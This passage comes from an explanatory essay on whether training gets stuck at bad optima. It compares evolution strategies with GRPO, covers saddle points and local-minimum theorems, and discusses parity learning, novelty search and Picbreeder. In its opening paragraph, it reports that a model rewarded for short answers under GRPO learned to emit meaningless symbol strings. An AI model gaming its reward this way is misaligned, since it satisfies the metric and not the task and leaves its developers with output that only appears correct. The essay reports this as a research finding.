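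Qiu and colleagues also rewarded a model for giving short answers. When trained with GRPO, the model sometimes learned to produce short strings of meaningless symbols, unless the researchers penalised it for moving too far from the original model. This did not happen in their runs with evolution strategies. The researchers suggest that averaging over many altered copies of the model smooths out a jagged reward landscape, but they say direct evidence for this is still missing.

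The advantage over reinforcement learning looks much less secure after a second comparison. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, used the same evolutionary method on two small models and four tasks, and GRPO came out ahead in seven of the eight cases. Two of the models and the Countdown task appear in both papers, so we can set the accuracies side by side:

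| Model on Countdown | Paper | GRPO | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | Qiu and colleagues | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | Abdi and colleagues | 56.4% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Qiu and colleagues | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Abdi and colleagues | 37.6% | 15.2% |

The GRPO figures differ far more between the papers than the evolutionary ones do, most likely because the earlier paper compared against a weak version of GRPO, although Abdi and colleagues also mention differences in settings and in how the two teams measured accuracy. More importantly, in both papers thirty random mutations per step can improve a model with a billion weights or more, which the error formula seems to rule out.

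### How thirty offspring can be enough

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, offer a good explanation. They trained a model with about 4 billion weights on four tasks, and with 300 steps evolution strategies beat GRPO on all of them. But the weights moved about 100 times as far. Most of that movement was a random walk in directions that made no difference to the task, and the expected distance for such a walk is

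distance = α · √(dT/N)

where d is the number of weights and T the number of steps. With their settings (α = 0.00075, d ≈ 4 billion, T = 100, N = 30) the formula gives 87. The distance they measured after the first task was 87.3.

So the gradient estimate is as noisy as the theory predicts, but most of the noise moves the weights in directions that barely change the loss. This resembles Wagner's drifting populations, and Hoy and colleagues point to similar random walks in the evolution of influenza. They also tested models at points on a straight line between the two methods' solutions and found no sharp drop in accuracy, so the two methods had found different parts of the same low-loss region.

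The drift still does harm, because directions that don't matter for one task can matter for another. After training on all four tasks, the model's score on a test of general knowledge had fallen from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO version's score had risen slightly. Abdi and colleagues found the same kind of forgetting, and it continued after the new skill had stopped improving.

A further result shows how different this method is from ordinary breeding. The geneticist Ronald Fisher compared an organism to a microscope with many knobs. The more knobs there are, the less likely it is that turning all of them at random will sharpen the image. In his model the chance that a random change helps is

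P = 1 − Φ(r√n / 2z)

where r is the size of the change, z the distance to the optimum, n the number of traits, and Φ(x) the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. If the change is a tenth as large as the distance to the optimum, it helps 31% of the time with 100 traits, but only about once in 3.5 million tries with 10,000.

In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) saw this happen when they trained a 7-billion-weight language model on small Sudoku puzzles, with 30 offspring per step. Partway through, almost none of the offspring still did better than their parent, yet the parent kept improving. Random changes of the same size do roughly the same damage to every offspring, so the differences between them still contain information about the slope, even when they all do worse than the parent. Combining the 30 changes keeps the useful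 part of each and partly cancels the rest. The result is still mostly noise. In theory, the ratio of sideways to useful movement is √((d − 1)/N) for d weights and N offspring, which is about 15,000 to 1 here.

The first evolution strategy, from 1965, compared one parent with one offspring and kept the better of the two. With mutations of this size, it would have stopped improving and appeared to have reached a peak. A breeder who only chose animals that outperformed their parents would stop in the same place. Smaller mutations produced some better offspring in these experiments, but the model learned more slowly because the useful differences were hard to tell from noise.

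The models in these experiments had already been pretrained by gradient descent, so the results don't show that mutation and selection can replace it in general. *Neural Thickets* (2026) suggests that pretraining leaves a model in a broad region of low loss where only a few kinds of change matter for a new task, so a random change has a fair chance of including a useful one. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reports that pretraining by mutation and selection needs large populations. According to *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026), training stalls if there are too few offspring to detect any difference in reward, and the number needed depends on how finely the reward distinguishes better answers from worse ones.

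### Who does the designing?

The comparison so far has been between evolution and the training of one network. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objects to a broader version of the analogy in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. In that version, gradient descent is like evolution and the trained network is like a human brain. An automatic search would do nearly all the design work and produce a general intelligence that no longer needed the search to think.

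Byrnes prefers a different analogy, in which the human genome corresponds to the program that engineers write, learning during a person's life to training, and the adult mind to the trained network. Engineers do the job of evolution in this analogy, so evolution has no counterpart inside the machine. As historical support, he points out that people designed aircraft without simulating the evolution of birds and invented every well-known learning algorithm.

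He gives a reason to expect this to continue. Automatic search is a good way to design something that is quick to test and far too complicated to write by hand, such as a program that recognises trucks in photographs. A learning algorithm, by contrast, can take weeks to test on a supercomputer, and its principles are fairly simple. His argument is weaker for systems such as GPT-3. He admits that GPT-3's trained weights do a kind of learning of their own while processing a text, but he doubts that this kind is enough for general intelligence. Researchers have also begun to use language models to propose changes in evolutionary searches, and those changes are much better than random mutations.

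Byrnes expects general intelligence to come from learning algorithms that nobody has invented yet, which would improve on current ones as transformers improved on what came before. His view supports the point that AI researchers, unlike breeders, can start again, but not the idea that scaling alone will succeed.

A partial defence of the analogy compares training to selective breeding instead of natural selection. Developers choose the text, tasks and rewards, much as breeders decide which animals to feed and which to mate. People turned wolves into dogs by selecting for behaviour around humans, and some of the resulting breeds would struggle to survive in the wild. This defence usually comes up in debates about whether AI systems will share human values, but it also applies to local optima. A new task or reward can turn a peak into a slope, as cefotaxime did for TEM-1. Developers can do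 this on purpose, for instance by giving a model easy problems before hard ones. But they still have to find a sequence of tasks that leads to the result they want, and such a sequence may not exist.

Gradient descent, like evolution, is a local search, so the first premise of the helicopter argument applies to a network's weights during training. But most of evolution's other handicaps, such as the wait for a lucky mutation and the need to survive at every stage, have no equivalent in gradient descent. Evolution's failure to produce a wheeled animal is therefore very weak evidence about how often a large network will get trapped. That depends on the shape of the network's own loss landscape, which researchers can measure.

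## Do neural networks get stuck at bad local optima during training?

Small neural networks often get stuck at bad local optima. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, a training run that worked from one starting point could easily fail from another. Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014) recall in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks* that this gave neural networks a reputation for being finicky and unreliable, which helped turn researchers towards methods whose loss has no bad local optima.

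Theory seemed to justify pessimism. In 1992 Blum and Rivest proved that training even a very simple network is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case in a reasonable time. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, writes that such concerns played a major part in shrinking the field. But such a proof concerns the worst possible data. People who trained larger networks on ordinary data got very similar results from different starting points, so bad local optima were either rare in large networks or did little harm.

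### Valleys, saddles and coin tosses

We call a point flat if every slope there is zero. To tell what kind of flat point it is, we need the curvature, which is how fast the slope changes. In the opening example, the curvature at x = 0.96 is positive (about 7.1), so the loss rises on both sides.

With n weights, the curvature depends on the direction. The Hessian is a table with n rows and n columns that contains all the information needed. The number in row i and column j gives how fast the slope for weight i changes as weight j increases. For any such table there are n directions, all at right angles to one another, whose curvatures don't mix. The curvatures along these directions are the eigenvalues of the Hessian, λ₁ to λₙ. Close to a flat point,

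change in loss ≈ ½ (λ₁v₁² + λ₂v₂² + … + λₙvₙ²)

where vᵢ is the distance moved in direction i. If every eigenvalue is positive, all directions lead up and the point is a local minimum. If some are positive and others negative, it is a saddle point. An eigenvalue of zero leaves the matter open, because the ground in that direction is level as far as this formula can tell.

Suppose the sign of each eigenvalue were an independent coin toss. A flat point in a network with n weights would then be a local minimum with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is one in four for two weights and about 8 × 10⁻³¹ for 100. With billions of weights, practically every flat point would be a saddle.

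The signs aren't independent, however, because all the eigenvalues come from the same table. In the standard kind of random table for two weights, the chance that both eigenvalues are positive is (2 − √2)/4, or about 15% instead of 25%. The eigenvalues of a random table tend to be spaced apart, so they are less likely to all be positive, and minima are even rarer than the coin-toss model predicts.

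A bigger problem is that the coin isn't fair. Training losses can't fall forever, so there is a lowest point where no direction leads down, however improbable the coin flips make it seem. One minimum also implies many others, because swapping two units in a layer, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the network's output. A layer of 100 units can be ordered in about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ ways, all with the same loss, so large networks have enormous numbers of minima.

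In 2007 the physicists Bray and Dean studied random landscapes with very many dimensions. They found that flat points far above the lowest level almost always have many downhill directions, and that the share of such directions shrinks at lower heights, so nearly all local minima lie close to the lowest level. Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues argued in *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014) that neural networks behave the same way.

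### A new way down can lead to the wrong place

Adding one weight to the opening example is enough to turn a minimum into a saddle. Let the loss be

g(x, y) = x⁴ − 2x² + 0.3x + y⁴ − y²

At x = 0.96 and y = 0, both slopes are zero. The curvature in the x direction is still about 7.1, but in the y direction it is −2. The loss falls from −0.71 whether y goes up or down, until it reaches −0.96 when y is about 0.71 or −0.71.

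But x stays at 0.96 throughout, in the worse of its two valleys. The best points have x near −1.04 and a loss of about −1.56. The extra dimension made it possible to escape one local minimum, but the path led to another local minimum.

Leaving a saddle can also be slow. If y is exactly 0, the loss has zero slope in the y direction, and gradient descent never changes y. If a little noise moves y to 0.001, then with a learning rate of 0.1 it grows by about 20% per step. It takes about 25 steps to reach 0.1, and the loss falls by only 0.01 in that time, so someone watching the loss could easily conclude that training had reached a minimum.

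### Measuring flat points in small networks

Dauphin and colleagues tested the claim about height on networks small enough to compute the Hessian exactly. They shrank pictures of handwritten digits and everyday objects to 10 by 10 pixels and trained networks to classify them. To find flat points, they used Newton's method, which divides the slope in each direction by the curvature. It is attracted to saddle points as well as minima, which is a defect in training but was useful here. For the digits, they ran 200 searches, half starting near the path of a training run and half from random weights.

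As predicted, flat points with higher error had more downhill directions. But the eigenvalues were distributed differently than in the physics model, and a great many were close to zero. Saddles in these networks therefore have nearly level ground around them, where gradient descent moves slowly.

The researchers then designed a training method that divides the slope in each direction by the size of the curvature, ignoring the curvature's sign, so that it moves quickly away from saddles. They tried it on a network with seven hidden layers that compresses and reconstructs pictures of digits. Gradient descent had stalled at an error of 1.0. The new method continued from that point and reached 0.57, compared with the best earlier result of 0.69. It used only information from around the current point, so gradient descent had probably stalled on a plateau rather than at a minimum.

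One of their results supports the myopia argument, which predicts that larger networks get stuck more often. On the small pictures, ordinary gradient descent kept up with the new method in the smallest networks but fell further behind as the networks grew. But all these networks were tiny, and the result doesn't show that gradient descent stopped improving permanently, only that it was slower than the new method.

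### A band of good minima, under strong assumptions

Choromanska and colleagues tried to derive the pattern mathematically. They studied networks of ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Under several assumptions, the loss of such a network has the same form as the energy of a spin glass, a magnet whose atoms point in irregular directions. Mathematicians had already worked out where the low flat points of spin glasses lie. Their results imply that large networks have a band of local minima just above the lowest possible loss, and that the number of minima outside this band shrinks exponentially as the network grows. Reaching the lowest point would take exponentially long, but Choromanska's team considered this unimportant because the weights with the lowest training loss often do worse on new data.

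They also trained 1,000 networks on small images of digits, each with a single hidden layer of 25 to 500 units. Small networks sometimes ended with poor results. Larger networks' results varied less, even after the researchers adjusted for their lower average loss.

The experiment is better evidence than the theorem, whose assumptions the paper calls "possibly unrealistic". One is that every route through the network has its own independent input, although in a real network many routes start from the same pixel. Another is that whether a unit is active doesn't depend on the input. Kawaguchi points out that under these assumptions the right answers disappear from the simplified loss, so the loss is the same whatever the network is supposed to learn. We therefore can't use the theorem to tell which tasks are easy to learn and which are hard.

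*The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (Baskerville, Keating and colleagues, 2020) extended the approach beyond ReLUs, but it too describes the original assumptions as very strong. According to *Random matrix theory and the loss surfaces of neural networks* (2023), more recent researchers have stopped trying to derive an explicit link between neural networks and spin glasses, and instead use spin glasses as a convenient setting for studying gradient descent.

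Yann LeCun's doubts about language models can't come from a belief that large networks get stuck at bad local optima, since he co-wrote the spin-glass paper, which helped make the case that they don't.

### No bad minima, and still a low ceiling

Kawaguchi proved that for deep linear networks trained with squared error, under mild conditions on the data, every local minimum is a global minimum, and every other point where the gradient is zero is a saddle. These networks have many layers but no ReLUs or similar units, so the output is the input multiplied by one table of weights after another.

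Depth still causes trouble because it can create saddles where the way down can't be found from the slope or curvature. A linear network with two weights, trained to output 1 when given 1, has the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)². This loss has a saddle where both weights are zero, with curvatures of 2 and −2, so a small push sends training downhill. With three weights the loss is (w₁w₂w₃ − 1)², and every curvature is zero where all three weights are zero, even though a way down still exists. Kawaguchi proved that linear networks with more than one hidden layer have saddles like this.

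A linear network can only compute linear functions, however many layers it has. So even without bad minima, it would fit the opening section's three points on y = x² no better than a straight line does.

Kawaguchi extended the theorem to networks with ReLUs, but only by again assuming that units are active at random, independent of the input. The network is linear when averaged over that randomness.

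### Proof that bad minima exist

Without such assumptions, the conclusion can be false. In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) studied a network that learns to copy another network. Both networks add up the outputs of k ReLUs, so a loss of zero is always possible. They ran gradient descent until it stopped, then used exact computer arithmetic to prove that a true local minimum lay very close to the stopping point. They found such minima, with loss above zero, for every k from 6 to 20.

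They also counted how often training ended in one, with 1,000 random starts for each combination of sizes:

| ReLUs in the target (k) | Learner has k | Learner has k + 1 | Learner has k + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% | 0% |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% | 0% |

In the smallest case, five of the learner's six units had each nearly matched a different target unit, but the sixth pointed away from the remaining target unit. The other five had each shifted slightly to compensate. To fix the mistake, training would have had to turn the sixth unit around, but every small step in that direction increased the loss.

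These minima are bad in the sense that a better point exists, but most people would be happy with the results. For k = 20, the trapped networks had an average loss of 0.033, about 99% lower than the loss of about 3.4 from always giving the average answer.

The table also shows that networks got trapped more often as they grew, as long as the target grew with them, so size alone does not protect a network. Having more units than the task required did help. This matters for language models because no one knows how large a network would have to be to match human text exactly, or whether today's models have any capacity to spare.

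### Fitting random labels

Image classifiers usually have capacity to spare. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) randomly relabeled the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, so that a network could only memorize the labels. A version of the Inception network with about 1.6 million weights, or 33 per picture, still learned to give the assigned label for every training picture. It scored 9.78% on new pictures, about what guessing gives with ten categories.

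On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network learned 95.2% of more than a million random labels from 1,000 categories, with the same training settings the researchers used for the correct labels. There were exceptions, such as AlexNet, an older network that failed to fit the random labels when the researchers added a penalty on large weights. But overall, gradient descent reached low training error even though the labels had no helpful pattern to make the task easier.

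Du, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, proved that this has to happen if the network is wide enough. Their proof follows the errors instead of the weights. For small steps,

errors after a step ≈ (I − ηG) × errors before it

where "errors" is the list of differences between the right answers and the network's outputs, I is the identity matrix (which leaves the list unchanged), and η is the learning rate. G is a table with a row and a column for every training example. It records how far a step that changes the output for one example also changes the output for another. If the smallest eigenvalue of G never falls below some positive number λ, each step shrinks the errors to at most 1 − ηλ times their previous size, and they approach zero.

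In a very wide network, each weight needs to move only a little because so many contribute to the output. G therefore stays almost the same throughout training, and its smallest eigenvalue stays positive. For residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input, the required number of units per layer grows as n⁴H² for n examples and H layers. With a million pictures, the n⁴ factor alone is 10²⁴. Real networks fit their data with a tiny fraction of that width, so the proof can't fully explain why they succeed.

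Kawaguchi and Huang (2019), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima for Generalizable Deep Neural Networks*, reduced the required network size to realistic levels. Their theorem needs the number of weights to grow only in proportion to the number of training examples, and they proved that no theorem of this kind can lower that requirement much further.

Language models usually have too few weights to meet that condition. In *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026), for example, researchers trained test models with about 2 billion weights on about 11 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so each model had to make more than five predictions per weight. Even with more weights, a language model couldn't reach zero loss, because the same opening words can continue in different ways.

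### Paths between solutions

Two training runs that start from different random weights end with very different weights, and the loss rises along the straight line between them. For VGG-16, an image classifier, the error halfway along that line reaches 90% on CIFAR-10, which is no better than guessing. Each solution therefore seems to lie in its own valley of the loss surface.

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, found that a path with a single bend can connect two solutions while avoiding the high loss on the straight line between them. They started with the bend at the line's midpoint, then repeatedly picked a random point on the path and moved the bend slightly in the direction that would lower the loss at that point. Training loss and test error were nearly constant along the final path. Draxler and colleagues independently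 found such paths using a technique from quantum chemistry, in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape* (2018).

The networks along such a path differ in what they compute, not just in their weights. Garipov and colleagues combined the predictions of an endpoint with those of a point less than halfway along, and the pair did as well as two separately trained networks. Trained networks can also be joined by more than one path. In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021) later found many-dimensional regions of low loss that join several trained networks at once.

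The valleys thus looked separate largely because researchers were looking along straight lines, much as Wagner's ridges can look like isolated peaks in two dimensions. But researchers have mostly demonstrated low paths for image classifiers, and only between solutions that training had already found. This doesn't show that a low path leads from those solutions to a much better one that nobody has found.

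### Why a large training run stops

Developers of language models usually stop training well before the model stops improving, because they have used up the computation or data they had planned for. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (2024) describes the usual practice of choosing the number of steps in advance and gradually lowering the learning rate over those steps. Each step is the learning rate times the gradient, so the weights hardly move at the end, whatever the slope. The loss curve therefore flattens whether or not the model has reached a minimum.

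The same paper analyses an alternative that keeps the learning rate constant for as long as the developers like. Whenever they want a finished model, they copy the current weights and train the copy with a quickly falling learning rate, which sharply reduces its loss. The main run can continue. The paper explains the drop in loss by comparing the loss landscape to a river valley, with steep walls on either side of a gently descending river. *Through the River* (2025) reports that several research groups working on different problems have arrived at much the same picture.

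*Neural Thermodynamic Laws for Large Language Model Training* (2025) reduces it to two variables:

loss = c(y) + ½ a(y) x²

Here y is the position along the river, x is the distance from it, c(y) is the river's height, and a(y) is the steepness of the walls. Noise in the gradient keeps x bouncing between the walls. If the noise has variance σ² and a is constant, the bouncing adds ησ²/(4 − 2ηa) to the average loss.

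If a = 1, σ = 1, and the river drops by 0.01 per unit of distance, then 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1 lower the river part of the loss by 0.1. The bouncing adds 0.026, so the measured improvement is 0.074. Cutting the rate to 0.01 for a few hundred steps removes most of the bouncing and reveals the progress already made at the high rate, bringing the measured improvement to about 0.098. A run at 0.01 from the start would have lowered the loss by less than 0.01 in the same 10,000 steps.

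Work on optimizers, the rules that turn gradients into steps, fits this picture. Many optimizers use momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026) concludes that momentum alone does little to speed up travel along a flat, gently turning river, and that it helps mainly by allowing a higher learning rate. The paper's subject is how fast training descends, and there is no bad local optimum to escape.

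High learning rates also rule out some minima. Gradient descent can't settle where the curvature is greater than 2 divided by the learning rate, because each step overshoots by more than the last. In the opening example, the curvature at x = 0.96 is 7.1, so gradient descent can't settle there at learning rates above about 0.28, which is why it didn't stay there at a rate of 0.6. *Understanding the unstable convergence of gradient descent* (2022) describes how a real network's loss can keep falling in the long run when the curvature is above this threshold, with many small rises on the way.

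Where a training run ends still depends on its settings. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) describes a trade-off in which noisier training tends to find wide basins and less noisy training finds deeper ones. The network's design matters too. *Lost in Backpropagation* concerns the last layer of a language model, which turns an internal list of D numbers into a score for every possible next token. During training, the gradient must pass back through those D numbers to reach the rest of the network. The researchers trained eight models whose main parts were equally capable, with D ranging from 32 to 4,096. Models with a smaller D learned more slowly, and the gaps in loss persisted throughout training. The models differed slightly in size, which could explain some of this. A developer might mistake this slow learning for a local minimum, but restarting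 from new weights wouldn't fix it.

### What nobody has checked

Examining a trained language model directly would help confirm all this, but even GPT-2, which is small by current standards, has 1.5 billion weights and therefore a Hessian with more than 2 × 10¹⁸ entries. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) says that computing all the eigenvalues is infeasible for models with billions of weights. It estimates the sharpest curvature indirectly and checks the estimate on a model with 14 million weights. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) notes that most existing studies of sharpness stop at around 10 million weights, and offers another indirect measure for larger models. The sharpest curvature helps in choosing a learning rate, but it doesn't show whether the loss curves downward in any other direction.

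Slopes are easier to measure. *Lying Is Just a Phase* (2026) reports the length of the gradient, which measures how steep the slope is, for six trained Pythia models on text held out from training. It fell from 89.4 for the smallest model (70 million weights) to 20.2 for one with a billion, and was 21.7 for the largest (2.8 billion). The gradient is zero at a minimum, and none of these values is close to zero. But a model at a minimum for its training text would still have some slope on other text, so this single preprint is only weak evidence that the models were not at a minimum.

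No theorem described here guarantees that training a transformer to predict text will avoid bad minima. Kawaguchi's main result is about linear networks, and the spin-glass result needs assumptions that no real network meets. Du and colleagues cover fully connected, residual and convolutional networks with squared error and enormous width. A text-predicting transformer has attention layers, in which tokens exchange information, and a different loss, and it usually has fewer weights than training tokens. Safran and Shamir's proof doesn't show that training such a model will hit bad minima, because it also concerns a different kind of network.

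For large models, the evidence therefore comes from experience with training them. If large runs often got stuck in bad local minima, some would end with much higher loss than others of the same size, and scaling laws could not predict a large run's loss from smaller runs as well as they do. This doesn't rule out the possibility that all runs end at a similarly mediocre loss, which would be just as predictable. Better optimizers and layer designs do lower the loss reached with a given training budget, so present training certainly falls short of the best possible weights. But much of that shortfall seems to come from slow progress and ending training early. Bad local minima are thus an unlikely explanation for whatever today's largest models can't do, and retraining one from new random weights would probably lead to much the same loss.

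## Can training reach a low error and still miss a better solution?

A network can fit its training data perfectly and still give poor answers on new data, because many sets of weights can fit the same examples. Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + x₂, and a network with two weights computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The training inputs are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), with outputs 2, 4 and 6. Because the two inputs are equal in every example, any two weights that add up to 2 have zero loss. Weights of 1 and 1 match the true rule, but weights of 3 and −1 fit the training data just as well and give 5 instead of 3 for the new input (2, 1).

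In this example, where gradient descent ends depends on where it starts. The two slopes are always equal, so both weights move by the same amount. A run from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1), and a run from (4, 0) ends at (3, −1). Developers can change this with weight decay, a small penalty on large weights. Of all the pairs that add to 2, (1, 1) has the smallest sum of squares, so with a slight penalty both runs end very close to it.

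A network generalises when it does well on data outside its training set. Theorems that rule out bad local minima can't guarantee this, because they don't rule out global minima of the training loss such as (3, −1).

### Perfect fits that generalise badly

Image classifiers that can memorise random labels have ample capacity for solutions like (3, −1), but ordinary training usually avoids them. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) found a way to make training reach them. They made several copies of each training picture, blanked out some pixels, and gave every copy a random label. After a network had memorised these labels, they continued training it on the original pictures with the correct labels.

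The table shows how accurately ResNet18, a standard image classifier, classified new pictures after training on CIFAR-10. In every case, the network classified at least 99.99% of its training pictures correctly.

| Second stage of training | Random starting weights | Start from memorised random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
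| With cropped and flipped pictures | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

With plain gradient descent, a bad starting point lowered test accuracy by almost 29 percentage points, even though the model fit the training data perfectly. In the second stage, the weights moved only about 0.2 times the size of the final weights, compared with 0.95 times from a random start. Training had therefore reached a perfect fit close to the bad starting point.

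The experiment shows that training can reach such solutions, but it doesn't show that they are common, because nobody trains a useful network on random labels first. The problem also looks fixable, since the standard additions to gradient descent removed the gap completely. Language models rarely have enough weights to memorise all their training text, but that text still doesn't determine how they should behave in situations unlike anything in it.

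### When the slope contains almost no information

Training can also fail to find a good solution because the gradient barely depends on where that solution is. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) demonstrated this with a parity task in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*. Each input is a string of d bits, and the correct answer is whether the bits at a secret subset of positions have an odd or even sum. If the secret positions are the first and third, the answer for 1011 is "even", because 1 + 1 = 2, and the answer for 1001 is "odd".

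In this problem, a nearly correct subset of positions is no better than guessing. Suppose a network uses the first, third and fourth positions when the answer depends only on the first and third. It is wrong whenever the fourth bit is 1, which is half the time. Any other incorrect subset also gives the wrong answer half the time.

To see what this does to the gradient, let h(x) be the right answer, written as +1 for even and −1 for odd, and let p(x) be the network's output. With the loss ½(p − h)², the slope for a weight w is

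slope = average of p · ∂p/∂w − average of h · ∂p/∂w

Only the second average depends on the secret subset. It measures how well the pattern of right answers matches the pattern ∂p/∂w. There are 2^d possible subsets, and the patterns of any two of them are uncorrelated. A single pattern can't match many uncorrelated ones at once, so the squared matches, added up over all the subsets, can't exceed the average of (∂p/∂w)². Averaging over the subsets and adding up all the weights gives

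average squared signal ≤ G² / 2^d

where G² is an upper limit on the average squared length of the list of all the ∂p/∂w. With 30 bits, 2^d is about a billion, so the part of the gradient that depends on the secret is typically at most about 1/33,000 of G. Training estimates the gradient from random examples, and it would take roughly a billion examples per step to bring the noise down to that level. That is about as many as there are possible inputs.

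In the experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used networks with one hidden layer that was easily large enough to represent the right answer. As the formula predicts, learning got harder as they added bits, and at around 30 bits the networks were still guessing after a reasonable amount of training. A deeper or wider network would not have helped, because the bound holds for any architecture. The researchers also say that local minima and saddle points don't seem to be the cause.

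Ordinary algebra, however, solves the puzzle easily. Each example gives one equation about which positions count, and slightly more than 30 random examples are usually enough to identify them. Parity therefore comes close to what the helicopter argument requires, because the network can represent the solution and a designer can find it quickly, but small improvements almost never lead to it.

*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) points out that the 2017 paper doesn't prove that gradient descent on random batches can't learn parity. A clever enough algorithm could reconstruct the secret subset from the gradients on individual examples. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) extends the difficulty to any collection of target functions that are almost pairwise independent, but makes an exception for carefully chosen inputs. With parity, for example,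 an input with a single 1 reveals whether that position is in the secret subset, so the gradient would contain plenty of information if most training inputs looked like that.

Most useful tasks also differ from parity in that partial knowledge lowers the error. For example, a model that has learned some grammar predicts text better than one that has learned none. Encryption is probably the closest practical equivalent to random parity, because people design it so that a nearly correct key is useless.

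### What intermediate steps change

Training on intermediate answers can make this kind of problem much easier. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained networks to determine whether a set of small pictures, each with one sloping line, contained an odd or even number of downward slopes. When the networks were given only the final answer, training slowed as the researchers added pictures, until it made no progress even after 20,000 steps. Once the researchers also supplied the direction of each line during training, the network learned the task within 2,500 steps.

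For the secret subset, the equivalent would be training data that show whether the running total is odd or even after each position. The learner would then only have to work out whether the latest bit belongs to the subset. This replaces one choice among a billion subsets with 30 choices between two options, each with a clear training signal.

Worked solutions in a language model's training text supply such steps. A reward for the final answer alone doesn't supply them, so the model must already produce useful steps some of the time before reinforcement learning can strengthen them. A model that can run programs can instead write a short one that solves the equations. The difficulty of learning parity by gradient descent therefore limits what training can put into the weights directly more than it limits what the whole system can do.

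### Rewards that lead into a dead end

In other problems, the objective provides plenty of information but leads the search in the wrong direction. Researchers call such an objective deceptive. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) gives an example in which a small neural network steered a simulated robot in a maze, using sensors for nearby walls and the direction of the goal. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT bred the networks, changing both their connections and their weights.

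In one version, a robot's score depended on how close it was to the goal when its time ran out. The maze had dead ends that stopped just short of the goal, while the correct route first led away from it. A robot that drove into a dead end scored better than one partway along the correct route, so selection kept favouring the robots that drove into dead ends.

In another version, the score ignored the goal and rewarded only novelty:

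ρ(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here x is the place where the robot finished, and μ₁ to μ_k are the k nearest places where other robots, past or present, had finished. Once many robots had finished in a dead end, any robot that finished there scored low, so selection favoured those that reached somewhere new. The program checked whether a robot had reached the goal only so that it could end the search.

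Selecting for novelty solved the hard maze in 39 of 40 runs. Selecting for closeness to the goal solved it in 3 and selecting at random in 4, so the apparently sensible score did no better than random selection. On an easier maze, selecting for novelty and selecting for closeness both always succeeded, but novelty needed only about a third as many trials.

However, the success of rewarding novelty depended much on the robots' surroundings. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, so that robots could leave the maze, rewarding novelty succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs and rewarding closeness to the goal in 2. Robots could now finish in endless new places, and reaching most of them did not help a robot learn about the maze. The range of things an AI system could do seems similarly open, so rewarding novelty alone would probably achieve little.

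*Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* makes the broader claim that the gradient becomes less informative as the objective becomes more ambitious. The hard maze fits this claim, but its designers built it to be deceptive. Text prediction is a more encouraging case, since language models have gained a wide range of abilities as their loss has fallen. But we can't tell from past gains whether some ability needed for general intelligence can be reached only if the loss first rises.

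### Breeding pictures with no target

Picbreeder, a website that Stanley and his colleagues set up, let people breed pictures. It showed each visitor 15 pictures, the visitor chose the most appealing ones, and the site produced altered versions of them. Visitors could also continue from pictures that others had published. Stanley reports in *The Picbreeder Experiment* that after seven years, more than 1,000 users had produced almost 10,000 pictures.

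Each picture came from its own small neural network. For every pixel, the network took in the pixel's position and its distance from the centre, and gave the pixel's shade or colour. NEAT started with very small networks and added units and connections over the generations.

Users found butterflies, cars and a skull this way. The skull took 74 generations, and its ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Someone looking for a skull would have had no reason to choose those images.

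In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tried to breed six of these pictures again, this time on purpose. They used the same software, but a program now chose the parents by how closely they resembled the target. Each run had 150 pictures per generation instead of 15, and lasted up to 30,000 generations.

| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Connections in the original | Average connections when re-bred |
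|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | 75 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | 57 | – |

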